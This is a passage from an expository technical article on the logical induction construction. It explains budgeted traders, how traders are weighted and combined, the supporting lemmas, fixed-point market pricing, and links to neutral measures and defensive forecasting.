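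This can leave a copy holding shares that the original meant to sell. The trader with the growing batches has $22 after its second batch, so a $100 budget leaves it $122 to spend. Its third batch of 1,000 shares costs $400. Budgeter cuts the order to 305 shares, which cost $122, and the copy can't sell them when the price rises to 60 cents. The copy makes none of the $200 profit that the original makes on that batch.

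A less strict test could value the copy's own holdings and consider only the worlds plausible today. In the worked example, the copy could then resume trading after the release of ψ and would still never be down more than $2. But the construction doesn't need this copy to resume trading, because another copy of the same trader has a budget of $3. That copy has $1.50 left in the worst world, so it buys both shares and keeps trading.

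Budgeter also makes no attempt to spread a budget over time, as a bettor who always stakes a fixed fraction of their wealth would.

### Why Budgeter shrinks an order instead of cancelling it

A simpler rule would cancel any order that risks more money than the trader has left. In the worked case, the trader has 50 cents left, and buying two shares of φ at price p risks 2p dollars. The simpler rule would let it buy two shares at 25 cents or less and none at any higher price.

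Suppose another trader with the same weight sells one share of φ at every price. Together, the two traders buy one share at 25 cents or less and sell one share above that. If they buy, they gain at least 75 cents in worlds where φ is true. If they sell, they gain more than 25 cents in worlds where φ is false. The market maker has to keep the gain to at most 25 cents on day 2 and to less on later days. No price does this, so from day 2 on its search for one would never end.

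With Budgeter's multiplier, the buyer's order is 2/max(1, 4p) shares. This is two shares at 25 cents or less, 1.25 shares at 40 cents and one share at 50 cents. The two orders cancel at 50 cents, so the market can settle at that price.

The multiplier can be written in the restricted notation for strategies. Earlier prices are known by day n, so the money left in each world is a fixed number, and only the loss on day n depends on that day's prices. The notation can express the reciprocal and the minimum that the multiplier uses.

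The bankruptcy test switches abruptly between trading and not trading, but this causes no trouble because the test depends only on past prices, which the market maker can no longer change. In *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, Kosoy (2017) proves more generally that the budgeted order varies continuously with today's prices as long as the original order does, even if the trader's orders depend on earlier prices in arbitrary ways, including with jumps.

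### Checking finitely many worlds

A program can carry out the procedure even though there are infinitely many plausible worlds, because by day n the trader has traded only finitely many sentences. Two worlds that agree on those sentences give its holdings the same value. If it has traded ten sentences, Budgeter has to check at most 1,024 combinations of truth values.

Budgeter must also determine which cases are plausible. It breaks the traded and released sentences down at each "and", "or", "not" and "if" until it reaches basic sentences that propositional logic cannot divide further. It then checks the combinations of truth values for these basic sentences, as described earlier. If a trader has traded φ, ψ and "φ or ψ", the three sentences have eight combinations of truth values. Four are logically consistent, and three remain once the deductive process has released "φ or ψ". The work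 can double with each new basic sentence, so the check may be very slow, but it always finishes.

Budgeter values the holdings as a whole, so it accounts for bets that cover each other. For example, the earlier order for ten shares each of φ and ψ costs $5. If the trader has a budget of $1, Budgeter cuts the order to a fifth while both sentences could still be false. After "φ or ψ" is released, the order can no longer lose money, so Budgeter does not reduce it.

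### Losses have a cap but orders do not

In that last case, Budgeter would also not change an order for ten million shares of each sentence. *Passing Troll Bridge*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that once the deductive process has released a theorem, a trader with any budget can buy as many shares of it as the trader can write down. That number can be enormous because a strategy can name an intermediate result and square it repeatedly. Starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives a number with 309 digits. A trader with a tiny budget can therefore outweigh a trader with a huge one.

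The post is about an agent that chooses its actions by looking at market prices. Its author wants one well-funded trader to be able to hold a price in place, so the post proposes a stricter filter that compares the money left with the number of shares in the order rather than with the possible loss. A market built with this filter is not a logical inductor. The filter holds back riskless trades that double in size as a price gap halves, as a limit of one share a day would. The original trader could exploit the market with such trades, but the combined trader contains only filtered copies and might not be able to.

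*Passing Troll Bridge* argues that all the properties Garrabrant and colleagues prove would still hold if traders' orders were limited, because the traders in the proofs keep their orders within their lowest possible wealth plus a constant, or can do so after small changes. If that is right, unlimited orders are necessary for the criterion itself but not for its known benefits.

### Proving the three properties

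Garrabrant and colleagues prove the two properties described earlier, that a copy never loses more than its budget and that Budgeter doesn't alter a trader that stays within its budget. They then use these to derive a third. The proofs are easiest to follow in terms of the *bankruptcy day*, the first day on which the original trader's holdings are worth −b dollars or less in some world plausible that day. Some traders never reach a bankruptcy day.

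Before the bankruptcy day, the copy makes exactly the same trades as the original. On each of these days, there is no past bankruptcy to stop the copy from trading. After that day's full order, the original is still worth more than −b dollars in every plausible world, so the order loses less than the money left in each of them. The procedure therefore multiplies the order by 1.

**The copy is never worth less than −b dollars in a plausible world.** Before the bankruptcy day, this holds because the copy and the original have the same holdings. The copy also starts the bankruptcy day with the original's holdings, and it can still trade that day because the test covers only earlier days. Its scaled-down order can't lose money in a world where the full order gains. If the full order loses, the multiplier is at most the money left divided by that loss, so the copy loses at most the money left.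 After the bankruptcy day, the copy makes no trades, so its holdings stay the same. The deductive process only rules worlds out, so any world plausible later was already plausible on the bankruptcy day, when the copy was worth at least −b dollars in it.

If the original trader exploits the market, so does at least one of its copies. The original's losses have a limit in that case, so a copy with any whole-number budget above that limit never goes bankrupt and makes all the original's trades.

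### Every budget at once

The last proof shows that a large enough budget exists but gives no way to find it. The earlier trader, for example, buys a share of "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof appears on day 100. A copy with a budget of $49 has spent all of it after day 98 and never trades again. Its 98 shares are worth $98 once the proof appears, so it ends with a profit of $49. With a budget of $50, the copy can keep trading until the proof appears, so it makes all the original's trades.

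One very large budget for everyone would not solve this. At 50 cents a day, a budget of $1 million lasts two million days, and some theorems take longer to prove. A program also cannot choose a large enough budget for each sentence. If it could compute a budget that would last until the sentence was proved, whenever a proof exists, then any sentence still unproved when the budget ran out would never be proved. The program could therefore decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, which is impossible.

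Garrabrant and colleagues enter a copy of every trader with each whole-dollar budget ($1, $2, $3 and so on) and give smaller weights to copies with larger budgets. Copies with too little money drop out, but if the original trader exploits the market, all copies above some budget keep trading. IssaRice notes that whole numbers are enough because the budgets only have to include arbitrarily large ones. By the same reasoning, budgets of $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on would also work.

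Entering each trader at every budget partly duplicates what a complete list of traders already contains. For example, the list includes a trader that buys a hundredth of a share of "1+1=2" a day and so never risks more than 49.5 cents. But with every budget entered, the proof doesn't require finding a version that trades on a small enough scale.

### The same procedure without logic

The three proofs require only a set of possible outcomes, a value for the trader's holdings in each, and a rule that excluded outcomes never return. They don't use the fact that worlds are assignments of truth values. Kosoy's post makes this explicit by replacing worlds with the points of a general space. A point could be an assignment of truth values or an infinite sequence of observations or real numbers. A probability distribution over the points replaces the price list, and a bet costs its expected payoff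 under that distribution. A sequence of shrinking sets of points replaces the deductive process. The bankruptcy test, the multiplier and the proofs carry over almost unchanged.

Kosoy's later paper on incomplete models applies the procedure to forecasting. Suppose a gambler has a budget of $2 and has lost $1.50 betting on earlier bits of a sequence of 0s and 1s. Its next bet is to buy two shares that each pay $1 if the next bit is 1. If the forecast probability of a 1 is 40 per cent, the bet would lose 80 cents on a 0. The gambler has only 50 cents left, so the multiplier is 0.625, as in the worked case. Each new observation rules out some continuations of the sequence, much as each released theorem rules out worlds.

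Kosoy uses budgeted gamblers to learn partial patterns. For example, every second bit might repeat the one before it while the other bits follow no rule that the forecaster knows. Kosoy proves that a forecaster can learn to expect the repeats whatever the other bits do. This result is good evidence that budgeting does not depend on logic, although Kosoy sets computation aside. Kosoy requires the space to be compact, which ensures that a continuous payoff has a lowest value but doesn't give a method for finding it. In logical induction, a program can find the worst case by checking finitely many combinations of truth values.

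Each gambler in these proofs also has to manage its own risk, so it places a new bet only when the best and worst possible totals from its earlier bets are at most $1 apart. If it bet more often, it might fail the bankruptcy test while still waiting for earlier bets to pay off.

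## Choosing the weights and making the sum finite

In the combined trader, Garrabrant and colleagues give trader k's copy with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The combined trader's strategy for day n is therefore the sum, over all positions k = 1, 2, 3, ... and all budgets b = 1, 2, 3, ..., of

2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (the day-n strategy of trader k's copy with budget b)

Each weight is the product of a trader weight, 2⁻ᵏ, and a budget weight, 2⁻ᵇ:

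| | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | All budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/2 |
| Trader 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| Trader 3 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/8 |

The weights of all the copies add up to 1, and the combined trader can never be more than $2 down in any plausible world. To see why, take one trader and ignore its trader weight. All its copies can lose a first dollar, and their budget weights add up to 1, so the first dollar costs the mixture at most $1. Only copies with a budget of $2 or more can lose a second dollar, and their weights add up to 1/2, so the second dollar costs at most 50 cents. The third costs at most 25 cents, and so on, for a total of at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = $2. The trader weights also add up to 1, so the limit for the whole list of traders is still $2.

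### What the weights must satisfy

Nothing in the argument depends on powers of two. The weights have to meet two conditions:

- Every weight is positive.
- The sum of weight times budget, over all the copies, is finite.

Kosoy uses the second condition for gamblers. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* likewise allows infinitely many traders in a market as long as their total budget is finite.

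The mixture's total risk can be infinite even when the budget weights have a finite sum. Suppose the weights are 1/(b(b+1)), or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Each equals 1/b − 1/(b+1), so when we add them up, everything cancels except the first 1. In the same way, the weights of all copies with a budget of m dollars or more add up to 1/m. The first dollar each copy loses therefore costs the mixture up to $1 in total, the second up to 50 cents, the third up to 33 cents and the fourth up to 25. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so the total risk is infinite even though each copy's budget is finite.

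A trader that keeps doubling its stakes can turn this risk into a steady loss. Suppose the market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, although the deductive process has already released it, and a trader sells 2ⁿ shares of it on day n. After ten days the trader is $1,023 down. Each of its copies has lost its whole budget or $1,023, whichever is less, and their weighted losses add up to 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/1,023, or about $7.51. After 20 days the total is about $14.44. The mixture keeps losing about 69 cents a day forever, before we apply the trader weight. A good trader that buys one share a day gains only 50 cents a day, so if it comes later in the list than the losing trader, its gains never make up for these losses. With budget weights of 2⁻ᵇ, the losing trader could cost the mixture no more than $2 in total.

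The same fractions do work as trader weights. If trader k has weight 1/(k(k+1)) and the budget weights stay at 2⁻ᵇ, the total risk is still $2. This works because a copy's possible loss grows with its budget but not with its trader's position in the list. Each trader's copies together risk at most $2 before the trader weight applies, so any trader weights with a finite sum keep the total risk finite.

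These weights are much larger for traders far down the list. Trader 100 has a weight of 1/10,100, whereas 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is less than one in a million trillion trillion. A trader's weight affects how long the market can take to learn from it. Kosoy's proof uses slowly falling weights for both budgets (1/b³) and gamblers (1/k², numbering them from 1), so the total risk is at most π⁴/36, or about $2.71.

The traders cannot all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the sum would be infinite. If the total risk is $2 and every budget is at least $1, at most 200 copies can have a weight of 1 per cent or more.

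### From an infinite sum to a finite one

The market maker needs the combined trader's strategy as a finite formula. Traders after the nth make no trades on day n, so only n traders have to be added up. But each has infinitely many copies, one for every budget.

All but finitely many of those copies place the same order. If a trader has traded at most 50 shares so far, it can't have lost more than $50, so its copies with budgets of $51 or more have never had an order cut. Instead of running Budgeter for each of these copies, the program can multiply the original trader's strategy by the sum of their weights.

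To do this, the program needs a limit on the size of the orders before it knows the day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate one from the formulas in the traders' strategies. Prices and reciprocals of the form 1/max(1, x) are at most 1. The limit for a sum is the sum of the limits for its parts, the limit for a product is the product of the limits for its factors, and the limit for the larger of two quantities is the larger of their limits. In the earlier formula min(1, max(0, 6 − 10p)), 10p is at most 10, so the method gives 16 as the limit on the size of 6 − 10p, and 16 shares as the limit for the whole formula. The true maximum is one share, but the overestimate only wastes computing time.

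Adding up these limits over all sentences and all days so far gives a whole number Cₙ that is larger than any active trader's possible loss by the end of day n, whatever the prices. The combined trader's strategy for day n is then the sum of two finite parts:

- for each trader k up to n and each budget b up to Cₙ, the copy's strategy times 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ
- for each trader k up to n, the original trader's strategy times 2^(−k−Cₙ)

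The second part covers every budget b above Cₙ, because the weights 2⁻ᵇ for those budgets sum to 2^(−Cₙ). "Original" here means the version of the trader in the list, which makes no trades before day k.

For a small case, suppose that on day 3 there are three active traders, none of which ever trades more than one share a day. None of them can have lost more than $3, so a limit of 3 is enough. Trader 1's part of the sum is

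1/4 × ($1 copy) + 1/8 × ($2 copy) + 1/16 × ($3 copy) + 1/16 × (original)

where the last term stands for all budgets of $4 or more. With four terms for each trader, the whole infinite sum comes down to twelve.

Suppose trader 1 buys one share of an undecided sentence every day, and the first two shares cost 60 cents each. It has lost $1.20 in worlds where the sentence is false, so its $1 copy has dropped out. The $2 copy has 80 cents left, which buys a full share at any price up to 80 cents. At such prices, trader 1 adds 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/4 of a share to the combined order. On day 1, when all its copies could afford the full order, it added half a share.

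Kosoy's version leaves the sum over budgets infinite, since it does not address computation. A program could not use Kosoy's budget weights directly, because the sum of 1/b³ over all budgets above a given limit is irrational and the notation for strategies allows only rational numbers. Weights of 1/(b(b+1)(b+2)) avoid this problem, because the weights of all budgets above C add up to exactly 1/(2(C+1)(C+2)). They also fall about as fast as 1/b³, and the sum of weight times budget is 1/2.

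### The dominance inequality

It remains to prove that the combined trader exploits a market whenever any efficient trader does. Garrabrant and colleagues derive this from an inequality that holds for every copy, on every day and in every world plausible on that day:

combined trader's worth ≥ 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (worth of trader k's copy with budget b) − 2

The mixture's worth is the weighted sum of the copies' worths. The chosen copy contributes its worth times 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. No other copy can lose more than its budget, so after weighting, all the others together contribute at least −$2.

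Suppose an efficient trader exploits the market. It has some position k in the list, and it still exploits the market if it starts on day k. By Budgeter's third property, its copy with some budget b also exploits the market. That copy's worth has no upper limit across days and plausible worlds, so by the inequality, the combined trader's worth has none either. The combined trader's worth also never falls below −$2, so the combined trader exploits the market.

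Since MarketMaker keeps the combined trader's gains below $1, the inequality also limits how much each copy can gain. A copy's worth times its weight, 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, must stay below $3. Trader 3's copy with a budget of $2 has a weight of 1/32, so its net gain never exceeds $96.

The inequality doesn't hold in reverse, so the combined trader could in principle exploit a market that none of its members exploits. For example, if trader k's gains stopped at 4ᵏ dollars, every trader's gains would be finite, but multiplying them by 2⁻ᵏ would still leave 2ᵏ dollars, which has no upper limit as k grows. The construction doesn't need the reverse direction, because MarketMaker sets prices that the combined trader itself can't exploit.

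### Many small traders inside one efficient trader

However, when one efficient program can run the whole family of traders, their gains cannot grow in this way against a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in their Parametric Traders lemma, using a weighted sum inside one trader.

The lemma concerns a sequence of traders T₁, T₂, T₃, ... that one trader can imitate. A program must be able to write out their code efficiently, trader k must do nothing before day k, and the same power of n must bound every trader's running time. Without this common bound, the first trader might take n steps, the second n², the third n³, and so on, and no polynomial would bound the time needed to run them all.

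By the lemma, there is no such sequence against a logical inductor in which every trader risks at most $1 and trader k is at some point at least k dollars ahead in some plausible world. This holds even if no single trader exploits the market, since each trader's gains may be limited.

To prove it, suppose there were such a sequence. The proof combines only the traders at positions 2, 8, 24, 64, 160 and so on, where the jth position is j × 2ʲ, and gives the jth of these traders weight 2⁻ʲ. The total risk is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1. The trader at position 64 has weight 1/16 and is at some point at least $64 ahead, so it contributes at least $4. In general, the jth trader chosen contributes at least j dollars at some point, and the others can take away at most $1. The proof skips the remaining traders because adding up all of them with weights 2⁻ᵏ would not give a contradiction. Trader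 k might then contribute only k/2ᵏ dollars, and these amounts add up to just $2.

The sum is therefore a trader with limited losses and unlimited plausible gains. It is also efficient because it runs few traders each day. On day 100, for example, it has to run only the four at positions 2, 8, 24 and 64. Such a trader would exploit the market, which is impossible for a logical inductor. The proof doesn't use Budgeter because each trader already limits its own risk to $1.

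The lemma helps show that the market does not rule out a whole theory that could still be true. Suppose a program lists an endless series of sentences that are all consistent with one another and with everything the deductive process will ever release. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a single positive number below which none of the sentences' prices can settle. Trader k in their proof buys up to k + 1 shares, but only at prices below 1/(k + 1) dollars, so it spends at most $1. Trader 9, for instance, buys up to ten shares at less than 10 cents each. If the price of one of the sentences settles below 5 cents, trader 9 completes its purchases. At every stage, there is a plausible world in which all the sentences are true. Trader 9's ten shares are worth $10 in that world, so it is at least $9 ahead. If there were no positive floor under the prices, every trader would complete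 its purchases, which the lemma rules out.

A variation of this proof adds another layer of weights. Let κ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given sentence, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. Then the sum of 2^(−κ) over all sentences is at most 1. Trader k spends at most 2^(−κ) dollars on each sentence, buying up to k + 1 shares when the price is below 2^(−κ)/(k + 1), so its total spending is again at most $1. As a result, the price of a sentence that is never refuted settles no lower than a fixed constant times 2^(−κ), which gives simple sentences a higher minimum price than complicated ones.

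### Weights that free up money

Fixed weights are less useful for showing that a market cannot keep offering small, safe profits. Suppose each trader in a sequence trades half a share in total and gains exactly 15 cents in every plausible world. If the weights add up to 1, the mixture also gains only 15 cents. Giving every trader a weight of 1 would collect all the profits, but many bets might be open at once, and their possible losses could grow without limit before any of them paid off.

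Garrabrant and colleagues solve this in their return-on-investment lemma by letting each new weight depend on which earlier bets have paid off. They first scale down the traders so that none trades more than one share in total. The weight of trader k is then

1 − (the sum of weight × total shares traded, over all earlier traders whose bets are still open)

A share can lose at most $1, so the open bets never risk more than $1 in total. If each trader trades half a share before weighting and all earlier bets are still open, the first four traders get weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These are the same halving weights as before, but later weights can rise again when earlier bets pay off. If the first trader's bet has paid off by the time the fifth starts, the open bets risk only 7/16 of a dollar, and the fifth trader gets a weight of 9/16.

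A bet counts as paid off, or "matured", once the trader has made most of its trades and has a guaranteed profit large enough to cover any losses on the rest. In this example, the trader must have traded at least 0.45 of its half share and be at least 10 cents ahead in every plausible world. The remaining 0.05 of a share can lose at most 5 cents, so the trader stays at least 5 cents ahead.

The trader that runs this scheme must be efficient, but checking whether a bet has matured requires recomputing old prices and plausible worlds, which may take an enormous amount of time. The trader therefore spends only a limited number of steps on these checks each day and treats a bet as open until a check succeeds. This may happen long after the bet matures, which delays the next bets, but the money in every bet eventually becomes available again.

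The sum of the weights is therefore infinite. If it were finite, the traders after some point would together tie up less than 50 cents. Once the earlier bets had matured, every new trader would get a weight above 1/2, which would make the sum infinite, a contradiction. Since each matured bet brings in at least 5 cents times its weight, the total profit grows without limit, while the open bets never risk more than $1.

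The general lemma covers any sequence of traders that a single trader can imitate, provided that each eventually makes at least some fixed percentage on every share it trades, in every world consistent with all the theorems ever released. The imitating trader must also be able to compute, from the prices up to day k, how many shares trader k will trade in total. Those totals must shrink towards zero as k grows if the traders are trading against a logical inductor.

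Garrabrant and colleagues use this to show that a logical inductor learns to predict its own later prices. Suppose a program efficiently writes a sentence φₙ for each day n, and the price of each φₙ reaches at least 60 cents at some later time. If φₙ cost only 40 cents on day n for infinitely many n, a small trader could buy one share on each of those days and sell it after the rise. It would make 20 cents on two shares traded, one bought and one sold, a return of 10 per cent. The lemma rules out infinitely many such trades, so the market must eventually stop pricing φₙ that low on day n.

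## Setting prices against the combined trader

At the start of day n, MarketMaker has a finite formula that gives the combined trader's order at any prices. It must find prices at which that order can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences are true.

### A rule for adjusting prices

Garrabrant and colleagues start from a rule that turns any list of prices into a new one. For each sentence, the rule takes the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, counting sales as negative, and adds it to the price in dollars. A result above 1 becomes 1, and a result below 0 becomes 0. If a sentence costs 40 cents and the combined trader would buy 0.2 shares, the new price is 60 cents. If the trader would instead sell 0.7 shares, the new price is 0. Adding shares to dollars is odd, as they admit, but the proof depends only on the direction of the change.

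A *fixed point* is a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, the combined trader buys a sentence only if its price is already $1, because the rule would otherwise raise the price, and likewise sells a sentence only if its price is already $0. A share never pays out more than $1 or less than $0, so the combined trader can't make a profit in any world.

When there is only one sentence to price, a fixed point is easy to find. If the combined trader would still buy at $1, the price is $1. If it would still sell at $0, the price is $0. Otherwise its order changes from buying to selling as the price rises, and because the order is continuous, it must be zero at some price in between. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) finds this price by repeatedly halving the range. If the trader would buy at 50 cents, the search continues above 50 cents, and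 if it would sell, the search continues below. Ten steps narrow the range to about a tenth of a cent.

Halving doesn't work with more than one sentence, because the order for one may depend on the price of another. Applying the rule repeatedly can also fail. Suppose φ costs p dollars and ψ costs q, and the combined trader buys q − p shares of φ and 1 − p − q shares of ψ. The rule then changes the prices from (p, q) to (q, 1 − p). Starting from (0, 0), the prices go to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0). They repeat this cycle forever and never reach the fixed point, where each sentence costs 50 cents.

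Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. In any finite number of dimensions, a continuous rule that sends each point of a solid cube to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point where it was. Prices for three sentences are the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides from 0 to 1, and prices for a hundred sentences are a point in a hundred-dimensional cube. The price-adjustment rule keeps the new prices inside the cube by cutting them off at 0 and 1, and it is continuous because the combined trader's order is. The number of dimensions is finite because the order involves only finitely many sentences, and MarketMaker prices all the others at 0.

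The rule may have many fixed points. Suppose the only trader is the one described earlier, which buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the more expensive. The rule then swaps the two prices, so any pair of equal prices is a fixed point. The proof works with any fixed point.

### Settling for an approximation

A program can't always write down the exact fixed point. If the combined trader buys 1 − 2p² shares at price p, the fixed point is the square root of 1/2, which is not a fraction. MarketMaker therefore accepts any prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in every world. Some fractions meet this condition because the gain is at most zero at the fixed point and changes continuously around it. MarketMaker tries every list of fractions for the traded sentences in turn until one passes. It can check each list because only finitely many combinations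 of truth values matter. The search always ends, though it may be extremely slow.

Over all days together, the combined trader therefore gains less than $1.

"Every world" includes worlds that break the rules of logic, such as worlds where a sentence and its negation are both true. In one of these worlds, every sentence the combined trader buys is true and every sentence it sells is false, so no trade loses money and the limit applies to each sentence separately. If the combined trader buys x shares at price p, then x(1 − p) can be at most 2⁻ⁿ. On day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, so the combined trader can buy a whole share only if the price is above 99.9 cents, but it can buy a thousandth of a share at 50 cents. Fletcher writes that it buys only at prices above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ dollars and sells only below 2⁻ⁿ, which is true of orders for at least one share but not of smaller ones.

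MarketMaker also doesn't use the deductive process. Its search doesn't require φ and "not not φ" to have the same price, or a proved sentence to have a high one. Prices become consistent with logic only because some traders bet against the inconsistencies.

### The most that one trader can win

As noted earlier, a copy's gain times its weight must stay below $3. Trader k's copy with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so its gain G in any plausible world satisfies

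G < 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ

This bound is calculated from two inequalities that Garrabrant and colleagues prove, the dominance inequality and MarketMaker's limit on total gains.

The calculation is a piece of bookkeeping. After weighting, a copy's winnings can come from only two sources: up to $2 from the budgets of its rivals and up to $1 from the market maker. Dividing this $3 by the copy's weight gives the most it can win:

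| Position | Budget | Weight | Limit on gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 1/4 | $12 |
| 10 | $1 | 1/2,048 | $6,144 |
| 10 | $5 | 1/32,768 | $98,304 |
| 30 | $1 | about 1 in 2 billion | about $6.4 billion |

The limit doubles with each step down the list and each extra dollar of budget. It is finite for every copy, which is all the criterion requires, but a trader far down the list may take a very long time to reach it.

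The same calculation works for other weights. With the earlier trader weights of 1/(k(k+1)), the copy at position 30 with a budget of $1 has a weight of 1/1,860, so it can gain at most $5,580 instead of $6.4 billion.

### A market with two traders

A small example shows how a bad trader can hold back a good one. Each day the market prices one new sentence, which is true, and the deductive process releases it the next day. Only two copies trade, each with a budget of $1:

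- The good trader is at position 10, so its weight is 1/2,048. It buys 0.9 − p shares at price p, which pulls the price towards 90 cents.
- The bad trader is at position 1, so its weight is 1/4. It sells p − 0.5 shares, which pulls the price towards 50 cents.

Suppose for simplicity that both trade from the first day and that MarketMaker finds the exact fixed point. The weighted orders then cancel:

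(0.9 − p)/2,048 = (p − 0.5)/4

The solution is p = 256.9/513, or about 0.5008. This is the average of 90 cents and 50 cents using the traders' weights, so the good trader raises the price by less than a tenth of a cent.

The good trader buys about 0.4 shares a day and earns about 20 cents. The bad trader sells only 0.00078 shares a day, because the price is so close to 50 cents, and loses about 0.039 cents. Its $1 budget lasts about 2,570 days, or seven years. By then the good trader has earned about $512. Once the bad trader is bankrupt, the price rises to 90 cents, and the good trader stops buying.

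The bad trader lasts so long because its large weight keeps the price near its own estimate, where it trades little and so loses little.

All of the good trader's winnings come from the bad trader, whose $1 budget is worth 25 cents after weighting. Dividing 25 cents by the good trader's weight of 1/2,048 gives $512. The general limit for this copy is $6,144, twelve times as much, because it allows for $2 of weighted losses by rivals and $1 from the market maker.

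The full construction would also include copies of both traders with every larger budget. The good trader's copies then have a total weight of 1/1,024, and the bad trader's start with a total weight of 1/2. Each dollar that the bad trader loses bankrupts another of its copies and halves the weight of those that remain:

| Bad trader's losses so far | Weight of its remaining copies | Price | Days to lose the next dollar |
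|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/2 | 50.1 cents | about 2,570 |
| $1 | 1/4 | 50.2 cents | about 1,290 |
| $2 | 1/8 | 50.3 cents | about 650 |
| $5 | 1/64 | 52.4 cents | about 90 |
| $9 | 1/1,024 | 70 cents | about 17 |

The price takes about 5,200 days to reach 70 cents, and most of that rise comes in the last few hundred days. It then continues to rise towards 90 cents.

The assumption of an exact fixed point matters only at the start. On the first two days, MarketMaker's limits of 50 and 25 cents would allow any price in the two-copy market, because the combined order is never much more than an eighth of a share. By day 20, the limit keeps the price within a thousandth of a cent of the fixed point.

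### A small weight with no rival

Without the bad trader, the combined order is (0.9 − p)/2,048 shares, which is zero only when the price p is 90 cents. The exact fixed point is therefore 90 cents from the first day. It would still be 90 cents if the good trader's weight were one trillionth, because a trader's weight affects the price only relative to the weights of other traders who trade the same sentence.

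MarketMaker's tolerance delays this slightly. For the first 11 days, the good trader's weighted order is too small to gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars at any price, so MarketMaker may choose any price. By day 20, the price must be between 88 and 91 cents. A weight of 1/2,048 thus delays the good trader by a few weeks when it has no rival, compared with seven years when it faces a single bad trader with a larger weight.

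### Neutral measures

The idea of adding up many tests and then finding a forecast that passes them all is much older than logical induction. Leonid Levin introduced a version in 1976, which Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* explains using statistical tests. A test gives every possible outcome a score, which may depend on the forecast. The average score, weighted by the forecast's probabilities, can be at most 1. A high score is evidence against the forecast, since a correct forecast has at most a 1 per cent chance of producing a score of 100 or more.

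A score is like the money a gambler has after betting with $1. Suppose the forecast probability of heads is p and the gambler buys s shares in heads at that price. The gambler ends up with 1 + s(1 − p) dollars after heads and 1 − sp dollars after tails. The average of these amounts, weighted by the forecast probabilities, is $1. If s is zero, both scores are 1.

Levin proved that for any test that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a forecast under which no outcome scores above 1. The result holds for a single coin toss, an infinite sequence of tosses, and any other *compact* space of outcomes. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) proves it with Sperner's lemma, a result about labelled triangles that also underlies a standard proof of Brouwer's theorem.

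With three outcomes, the forecasts form a triangle, and each corner represents certainty in one outcome. Each outcome has a region, consisting of the forecasts that give it a score of at most 1. Every forecast must lie in the region of at least one outcome to which it assigns positive probability, because otherwise the average score under that forecast would be above 1. So each corner lies in its own outcome's region, each edge is covered by the regions of the outcomes at its two ends, and the three regions together cover the triangle. Sperner's lemma then implies that the three regions share a point, and the forecast at that point gives all three outcomes a score of at most 1. The same argument works for any finite number of outcomes, and compactness extends it to infinitely many.

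The result requires compactness. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) shows that it fails if the outcome can be any whole number. Any forecast must give very large numbers very small probabilities, so a test can give them arbitrarily high scores. This can't happen in logical induction, because every sentence has only two possible truth values.

A forecast passes every test at once if it passes a single test that combines them. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (Canel, 2026) lists all the tests that an algorithm can generate and adds them up with weights 2⁻ⁿ. A forecast that passes the combined test is called a *neutral measure*, and no outcome can count as evidence against it. Both this method and logical induction list the opponents (tests here, traders in logical induction), add them up with shrinking weights and use a fixed-point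 theorem to find a forecast.

No program can compute a neutral measure. If one could, a second program could use it to build an infinite sequence of bits, always choosing a next bit to which the measure gives a probability of at most 2/3. The measure would then give the whole sequence a probability of zero, so a test for this sequence would reject the measure. MarketMaker's prices are computable because each day it handles only finitely many traders, all with time limits, and only has to find an approximate fixed point.

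### Defensive forecasting

In *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), Vovk, Takemura and Shafer turned the same idea into a practical method. They describe a game in which a player called Forecaster predicts a series of yes-or-no events and another called Skeptic bets against the predictions. In each round, Skeptic first announces how many shares to buy at every possible forecast, and the number must vary continuously with the forecast. Forecaster then chooses a forecast, and the outcome settles the bet.

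Forecaster can always prevent Skeptic's capital from growing by choosing a forecast at which Skeptic makes no bet. If there is no such forecast, Forecaster chooses 1 if Skeptic always buys and 0 if Skeptic always sells. This is MarketMaker's fixed point in the case of a single sentence. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Levin with essentially introducing this approach.

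The method becomes useful when Skeptic's strategy combines bets against many kinds of bad forecast. For example, Skeptic might bet part of its capital that events with a forecast of about 30 per cent happen more often than that, and another part that they happen less often. If neither bet makes much money, about 30 per cent of these events must happen. Vovk and colleagues mix such bets for forecasts across the whole range from 0 to 1. They tried a simplified version on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of a standard rule based on the share of ones so far. They fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, they rose again but stayed around 50 per cent for a while.

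The quality of the forecasts depends on the bets they have to withstand. Perdomo and Recht show that if the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the method repeats the previous outcome as its next forecast. After T rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/T, but if the events are coin tosses, about half of the forecasts are wrong even though each is made with complete certainty. Logical induction avoids relying on such weak tests by including every efficient trader.

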